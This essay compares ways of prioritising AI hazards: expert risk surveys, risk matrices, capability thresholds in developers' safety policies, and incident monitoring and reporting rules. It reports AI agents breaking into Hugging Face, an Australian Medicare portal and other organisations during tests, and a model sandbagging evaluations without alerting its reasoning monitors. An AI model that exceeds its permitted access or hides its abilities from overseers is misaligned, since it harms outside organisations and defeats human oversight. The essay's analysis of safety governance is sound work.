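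They also warn against treating 10% as an objective threshold, because small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. We also cannot simply combine the 18 risks. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, the combined chance could be close to that of the most likely risk, about 21.5%. The experts did not estimate the combined chance.

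Slattery (2026), one of the study's researchers, posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the only reply, from Vasco Grilo, raised a good objection. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question were about all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only have become associated with them because people now use it almost everywhere.

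The objection applies most clearly to inequality and environmental harm, which would exist without AI. An expert who expects mass unemployment has to decide how much of it to blame on AI, and two experts with the same expectations could give very different answers. Asking experts about the same harm from any cause would have given a baseline. The objection applies less to harms that depend on the AI system itself, such as those caused by a system acting against its developer's instructions.

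### Cox's objection to risk matrices

Many registers show their ratings on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) points out that little research rigorously tests whether these grids improve decisions, and shows mathematically that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Even the simplest grid can rank risks by likelihood and severity. Suppose we score both from 0 to 1 and call anything above 0.5 "high". A risk that is high on both gets top priority, and a risk that is high on only one gets medium priority.

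| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Priority on the grid | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | 0.55 (high) | 0.55 (high) | Top | 0.30 |
| Network intrusion | 0.45 (low) | 0.95 (high) | Medium | 0.43 |

The grid ranks the scam calls above the intrusion, although the intrusion has over 40% more expected harm. This happens because the grid puts severities of 0.55 and 0.95 in the same band but likelihoods of 0.45 and 0.55 in different ones.

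The grid never ranks a risk that is low on both counts above one that is high on both, because the first has an expected harm of at most 0.25 and the second has more than 0.25. A risk that is high on only one count can have almost any expected harm up to 0.5, so mistakes happen when the top-priority risk has an expected harm between 0.25 and 0.5. Adding cells would make each one narrower but would not remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's result that the two rankings agree only if the designer of the matrix follows certain rules.

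This error can occur only when one risk is more likely and the other is more severe, since a risk that is higher on both counts can never rank lower on the grid. AI hazards often differ in this way. Scams are common and usually limited in scale, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and enormous. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes an example of the error, from Cox, in which a grid based on a US military standard puts two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

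The Delphi study avoids part of this problem by asking for probabilities, but its average severity scores have a similar weakness. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3), while another has a 50% chance of negligible harm (level 1) and a 50% chance of catastrophe (level 5). Both average 3, even though the first would cause at most 99 casualties and the second has an even chance of causing more than a million deaths. Averaging treats every step on the scale as equally large, but the last step is vastly larger than the others. For rare disasters, the probability of catastrophe is more informative than the average severity.

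### The reply from people who use matrices

Risk consultants who use matrices accept much of this. Talbot (2018) writes that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. He still finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and focusing decision-makers on the highest risks, and says the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. Talbot also argues that critics study badly defined matrices without the information that people put into them. He compares this to finding a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which does not show how people use the drug in practice.

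This is a reasonable defence of the workshop but a weaker one of the ranking, since a group could have the same discussion and then discard the grid. Talbot also argues from professional experience, which does not supply the evidence that Cox found missing.

Organisations can make the method more reliable in three ways. They can sort risks into two or three broad tiers and leave the risks within each tier unranked, as the 2020 bioengineering scan did with its final list. They can write down the assumptions behind each rating, so that critics can challenge the reasoning as well as the rating. They can also review a rating whenever something relevant happens rather than wait for an annual meeting.

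Broad tiers work well only if the top one is small. If the cut-off were a 10% chance of catastrophe, the top tier in the Delphi study would hold 18 of 24 risks under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years "intolerable" and probably require action. That may be a good argument for more safety work overall, but a team that can follow only four hazards closely would still have to choose among the 18.

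Recording assumptions and reviewing them after events are more promising because they deal with change directly, but they take continuous work. For the hospital group's entry, someone has to follow the relevant tests and have the authority to reopen the rating the same day.

### What a five-year rating leaves out

Even an accurate five-year probability may not help with next month's decisions, because it doesn't show when the harm is likely to occur. Suppose the chance of an AI-related catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks really is 21% over five years. If the danger is constant, that is about 0.4% a month. But almost all of that risk could fall in the final year, once models have become far more capable, or in the next six months, before defenders have repaired their systems. Each case would need a different monitoring plan, and the experts did not say when they expected the harm.

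The last round of ratings also took place in November 2025, seven months before the paper came out in June 2026. In between, developers produced the cyber models of spring 2026, which they considered risky enough to restrict. The same experts might now give cyberattacks a higher probability, or a lower one if they were impressed by how many flaws defenders had repaired with those models. The only way to find out is to ask them again, and the original three rounds of questions took three months.

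The study shows that experts take AI-enabled cyberattacks very seriously, which a hospital group reading it probably already knows. The group's schedule for installing patches depends on an assumption in its own risk register that attackers need at least 14 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. To check that assumption, the group needs recent tests of how quickly the best available models can build a working attack.

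## Watching AI capabilities first

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how quickly the model turns a newly announced software flaw into a working attack. Supporters of watching capabilities first want to use tests like this to decide which hazards get attention. They include the leading AI companies; METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do; and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tracks how fast models' cyber skills improve.

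Their main argument is that capability comes first in the chain from model to harm. Nobody can misuse an ability that no model has, so a test can give a warning before there is any misuse to observe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, adds that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. Learning that way is much less acceptable if the first accident could be an engineered pandemic.

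A company can also decide how it will respond to a test result before the model exists. Once it has a finished model to sell, and competitors with models of their own, it has more reasons to decide that the danger is acceptable.

### From a harm to a trigger

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government is meant to act. Setting one starts with describing how the harm could happen. Stelling and colleagues cite a scenario from Meta in which an AI system breaks into a company's network by itself and holds it to ransom, even though the company has installed every security update and protects its accounts with more than a password.

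The developer then works out which abilities the attack depends on. Here the model would have to break into a network, move from one machine to another and keep going without human help. Each ability needs a test, such as an attack on a practice network. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes two kinds of test. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers, and decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then order slower checks, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. An internal safety group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

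An attacker may bypass a model's refusals, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse and gives them the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the abilities of these systems depend on the prompts and tools people give them. A model can therefore cross a threshold months after its last test, even if no one has retrained it.

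The trigger should sit below the level at which the model becomes dangerous, because safeguards take time to build. A simple rule for a test with a numerical score would be:

trigger = dangerous score − monthly rise × (months to build safeguards + months between tests)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60%, scores rise by 5 points a month, the safeguards take three months to build, and the company tests once a month. The trigger should be 60 − 5 × (3 + 1), or 40%. If one test gives 39%, just below the trigger, the next should give about 44%, which leaves just over three months to build the safeguards.

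Setting a trigger below the danger level only works if progress is steady. If the next model scores 64% instead of 44%, it crosses both at the same time. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, but a margin is only enough if the jump is smaller than the margin. After a larger jump, the developer can still delay the release while it builds the safeguards, but a hospital that relies on the same test has no control over the release.

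### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

SaferAI recommends measuring both how dangerous a model could be (the key risk indicator) and how well its safeguards work (the key control indicator). If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level too. If the company can't achieve that level of control, it should pause development or deployment until it can. Stelling and colleagues use this method to judge companies' policies.

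For computer intrusion, a pair of thresholds might require that if a model can break into a well-defended practice network in one attempt out of ten, its safeguards must block at least 99% of experts' attempts to get such help from it. Without the 99% threshold, a company could add almost any safeguard and claim to have kept its promise.

Recent figures from OpenAI show why the pass mark matters. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the announcement gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether it is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). OpenAI's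 other defences, including automatic monitors, should make a successful attack less likely than that.

To set a pass mark, a company first has to decide how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies of 12 AI companies, and all scored below 25% on defining that level. The policies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

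### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, and its models crossed both in 2026, at least in the company's own judgement.

| Level | What the model can do | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Tighter security, and strong safeguards against misuse before public release |
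| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them |

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, OpenAI predicted that its models would reach High "in the near future". Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short news item, that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, followed in February. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords. OpenAI's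 *Cyber Safety* explains that automatic monitors also sent high-risk requests to an older model with weaker cyber skills.

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it also could not rule out the higher level, Critical, for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's network access, paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules, and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

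On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, another of its measures, adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

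The large run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Experts had tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

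OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release as GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber skills. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that, for everyone else, the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it. In November the company gave a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it only to vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla considered highly severe, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

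This is fairly good evidence for watching capabilities. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards 25 days before it confirmed the rating, while it still controlled all access to the model. But the slowdown had two causes, the threshold and an incident during an OpenAI cyber test in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two-week pause followed that incident. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so models below the top threshold had already attacked an outside company.

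The response was also milder than the 2025 policy seemed to require. OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, and a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to that level. On 18 August OpenAI still described the revision as future work, and smaller-scale training continued. The company could reply that the policy requires a halt only for a confirmed Critical model, and that it had sufficient safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. The policy's wording allows that reading, but a reader in 2025 could reasonably have expected a complete halt.

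### Thresholds that bring no response

Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and, as the news site Semafor reported, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is defensible because one company's pause achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But companies are under the most pressure to release models early when the race is close, so the exception applies when the pledge would have mattered most. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic may be right, but the old pledge no longer settles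 the question, so outsiders have to judge from the safeguards themselves.

OpenAI has a narrower exception, under which it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

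xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy but removed them from the final August 2025 version. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber skills.

Other critics doubt that even the written promises commit companies to much. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation. The events of August 2026 show that a company may take costly measures without a guarantee, but not that it will do so next time. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own policy, but it would be hard to show that a company had violated a promise only to consider a pause.

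### What a biology test can show

In biology, an accurate test result can still be a poor forecast of harm. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. A high score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but a novice still has to do the physical work.

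In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, asked biosecurity specialists how AI would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems. Most of the specialists did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done so.

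The risk may have risen less than fivefold, because part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect changes other than AI matching virologists. Specialists who imagined that happening in the 2030s may also have imagined cheaper laboratory equipment and AI agents that can order supplies, neither of which had arrived by 2025. Their surprise is still a good reason to ask them again.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

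Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial makes an enormous effect unlikely for the models it tested, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It is also weak evidence about newer models, several of which had been released by the time the results came out.

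The virology test and the trial measure different steps on the way to harm, so their results don't conflict. The test score was a good reason to start the trial and add safeguards that were cheap and easy to reverse, but it was a poor basis for estimating how many more people could make a weapon.

### Tests that run out or mislead

A test stops measuring progress once models can solve all of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

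METR has a similar problem measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Such a result can show that a model has crossed a threshold of, say, eight hours, but not how close it is to a threshold of 40 hours, so nobody can tell how much of the safety margin is left.

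Models may also reach the maximum score on harder tests. Expert assessments like the browser attack have no maximum score, but they are slower and harder to compare between models.

The opposite problem is a model that recognises a test and holds back, which researchers call "sandbagging". The developer would then rate it below a threshold it had crossed. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning, where it was less likely than its predecessor to write anything incriminating. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so they show that it can hide its abilities, but not that it would do so without being told to.

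OpenAI's policy is to either find test methods that overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The second option is safer, but if the company has to assume that a model might be Critical whenever it can't trust a low score, it will apply the strictest safeguards to some harmless models too.

### Hazards without a threshold

OpenAI sets thresholds for a hazard only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, and a test that closely tracks the danger. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not cause it in the same way with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

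These criteria keep the list short, which helps a team that can follow only a few hazards. But because they require a test, even a very dangerous hazard may have no threshold if nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some of these hazards in a second group for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and its ability to undermine its own safeguards.

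Other hazards fall outside both groups. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the policy because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now deals with it through product rules. Delusions reinforced by a chatbot would probably not fit the definition either, since they develop gradually and affect people one at a time. The company does study its models' effects on emotional well-being, but under this policy no score for those effects would delay a release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, partly to meet the company's legal obligations.

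The rest of the industry has similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February rewrite. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would score 54%.

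None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, suggest that their testers may come across new risks, and the chip maker NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company commits to a process for finding them. Nine cover only two to four areas of risk, usually including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and most don't explain why they left others out. Cohere does explain that it excludes self-replicating AI, among other hazards, partly because research on how likely it is remains immature. OpenAI treats the same lack of evidence as a reason to do more research.

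The scores measure what companies have written down. A company may do more in private or fail to do what it has promised, and a policy can score well for a threshold that is far too high. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, and SaferAI helped to write G42's policy, which came third. Even so, a public commitment to look for new risks would be easy to find in these documents.

The Hugging Face break-in shows what such a search might have found. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. After the incident, it extended the monitoring and wrote a new test using the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been running. The test measures whether a model attacks the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6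 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra, which is much better at breaking into computers, never tried.

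## Watching incidents and misuse first

The main attraction of watching incidents is that they can reveal a hazard that nobody predicted or designed a test for. OpenAI had no threshold for an agent that attacks an outside company during a test, but Hugging Face still noticed the attack.

Supporters of this approach also doubt that capability is a good guide to harm. A model may be able to help with something that few people want to do, or that takes skills and equipment it can't supply, which may be why novices in the 2026 biology trial gained no clear benefit. And chatbots that reinforce delusions can hurt people without crossing any threshold in a developer's policy. If a regulator can follow only a few harms, supporters think it should start with those already happening and getting worse.

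The most prominent supporter of this approach is the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes publicly reported cases as "a useful starting point for building the evidence base" for AI policy. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that systematically monitoring incidents has made aviation, nuclear power and medicines safer. They also interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or severe. One of the team, Sean McGregor, works at the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database.

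### Where the records come from

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day, and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. It defines an incident as an event that has caused harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Hazards include near misses but also much vaguer worries. A model then adds details such as the country and type of harm, and checks whether the monitor already has an entry for the same event.

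The AI Incident Database relies more on people, who submit news reports for its editors to assess. It counts a continuing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident, so its totals are much smaller. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

News reports rarely contain enough detail to explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort cases into broad types. Preventing a repeat usually requires the system's logs, which only the developer or the organisation using the system has.

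Developers' threat reports do draw on such logs. A company searches its usage records for signs of misuse, suspends the accounts responsible and publishes some of the cases. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. These reports can include failed attempts that newspapers would never cover. But the number of cases depends partly on how hard the company looks, a problem that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) calls detection investment bias. A company that doubles its monitoring team may report more misuse even if misuse has not increased. Companies can also leave out cases that would embarrass them.

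### Why the counts do not measure harm

The OECD's monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). In the first eight months of 2026, the monitor recorded more than 4,600, a pace of about 6,900 a year. The report warns that these totals don't show how fast actual incidents are growing, because they are affected by news coverage, reporting biases and changes in the OECD's methods.

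One such change came in November 2024, when the OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models. It then began relabelling its earlier entries, but unless it has finished, some of the rise between 2024 and 2025 may come from the new method. News coverage of AI has also grown, and according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

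Many entries also describe no harm. In November 2026 the monitor listed a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and Norway's decision to restrict new data centres. Both fit the OECD's definition of a hazard. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) wanted only incidents that had caused harm, so they removed hazards, along with duplicates and cases already in two other databases. This left 6,129 incidents from the monitor since 2016. Two months later, the monitor listed about 18,900 entries.

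Duplicates are hard to avoid because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. If a family sues a chatbot company six months after a death, the lawsuit will probably get its own entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

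Even a perfect list of reported cases would combine three things, which we can write as:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use doubles and the share of harms recorded rises by half, the number of records triples even though no system has become more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in how often chatbots respond badly to people at risk of self-harm. They estimated that the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12 over the same period, which on its own would suggest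 that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. OpenAI also measured the quality of responses on particularly challenging conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining cases the trend was unclear. A regulator could reasonably conclude that safeguards were helping and still give the problem more attention, because more people were getting bad responses.

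Other biases affect which harms get recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that news-based records favour sudden and alarming events. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that a journalist could report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that technical incidents in which nobody dies are also likely to be missing, including many cases of AI systems deceiving people. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that underreporting may be growing because AI failures are becoming too routine to be news, and that this may outweigh any extra reporting from greater public interest in AI. If so, actual harm may be growing faster than incident counts.

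Companies do little to fill these gaps voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues found that those responsible for the AI systems reported fewer than 2% of incidents. They also compared 1,901 incidents with US-listed companies' risk disclosures to investors. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This difference is unsurprising, since the law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors.

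### How long the 2026 cases took to surface

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies, where journalists could not see them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's agent incident | May | By about 19 September | About 19 September |
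| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Government: 10 September; public: late September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July |

The Hugging Face attack surfaced fastest because the victim disclosed it. OpenAI's technical report says the company traced the attack to its agents four days after the disclosure. In the Anthropic cases, faulty test environments gave the models access to outside systems, according to the World Internet Conference. Those cases went undisclosed for up to about four months.

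The Medicare case is the best documented. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When the agent couldn't get some information from a portal, it found a way in and read non-public files, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI took 84 days to email the agency that runs the portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

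Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents that show how long each stage of the delay lasted. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, so it went unnoticed for up to 55 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to send the email, which went to an inbox that the agency checked once a day. Agency staff saw it about a day and a half later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body most likely to recognise a wider pattern, did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

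OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before contacting those affected. He said it had since learned to share even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the email. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so the cases in the table are probably a small part of the total.

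Companies have a good reason to delay publication, since announcing a flaw before its owner has repaired it invites attacks. OpenAI's September reporting framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. But a company can delay publication and still tell the victim the same day.

### Reporting deadlines

The EU, California and New York have each set deadlines for AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU's deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's are in a law, SB 53, and New York's are in the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

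| Rules | Deadline after the developer learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the first 55 days, because both start only when the developer learns of the incident. A strict deadline could discourage a company from looking for incidents unless the law also requires it to monitor its agents.

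These rules probably wouldn't have covered such a minor breach either. Mengesha and colleagues say the two American laws cover only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires the reports to be public. The EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. An Australian agency might therefore not learn of an incident even if the developer met every reporting deadline.

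Australia plans to require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, with legislation due in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell victims. The government has not yet said how quickly companies must report. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

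### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Aviation has offered similar protection for decades. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident in the same place. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

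The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of near misses and unsafe conditions to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. This does not cover accidents or crimes.

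AI developers could copy much of this. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it. No law in the table clearly requires the developer to report this, because nobody was hurt. But if the developer could send a confidential account to an independent body, other companies could check their own firewalls within days. Few governments have such a system. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

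Other parts of the aviation system would be harder to copy. A pilot usually knows when something has nearly gone wrong, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing billions of tests and training runs. Airlines also know how many flights they operate, so an analyst can tell whether the rate of near misses is rising. And because there are only a few leading AI developers, removing a company's name may not hide its identity.

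If reports stay confidential, however, outsiders can't hold a developer to account for repeated failures. Aviation limits this problem by investigating accidents publicly. AI would need a similar division, with near misses reported confidentially and cases in which someone was harmed investigated publicly.

### Do small incidents come first?

The main objection to watching incidents is that the data arrive too late for rare catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in ten years (0.99^10), so a decade without one is little reassurance if the first could do the most harm.

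Supporters reply that smaller incidents usually come first. Suppose each incident of a certain type has the same independent chance, *p*, of being catastrophic. Then:

chance of at least *n* smaller incidents before the first catastrophe = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one agent break-in in 200 is catastrophic, the chance of seeing at least ten smaller ones first is about 95%. If models improve so much that one in five is catastrophic, that chance falls to about 11%. Smaller break-ins are therefore likely to provide warning while catastrophic ones are rare, but a capability jump could quickly make such warning less likely, without any sign in the earlier records.

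In 2026, smaller incidents came before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had been breaking into outside organisations since April, and OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal 23 days before the Hugging Face attack began. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach immediately, it could have had about three weeks to restrict its agents' internet access. But the breach gave no usable warning, because OpenAI found it only in a review that it started after the Hugging Face attack, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains.

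These few cases can't show how often smaller incidents come before a serious one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it was looking for earlier failures, and nobody knows how many similar breaches led to nothing worse.

A smaller incident is also useful as a warning only if the larger one could happen in much the same way. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal is a good warning about agents that break into hospitals, but a thousand deepfake scams are almost no help in judging the risk of an engineered virus. For biological weapons, the closest thing to a smaller incident might be a developer blocking a user's suspicious requests. Threat reports could include such cases, but probably nobody would know about the requests if the user had downloaded an open-weight model.

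Deliberate attacks are especially hard to track this way because attackers hide their attempts, and victims rarely report the failures. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they say their method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm.

Incident data are most useful for common harms and for accidents involving agents, provided that someone finds the accidents quickly. To make that possible, developers have to search their own agent logs continuously and share what they find within days. A government that relied on news-based databases would not have learned of the Medicare breach until late September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

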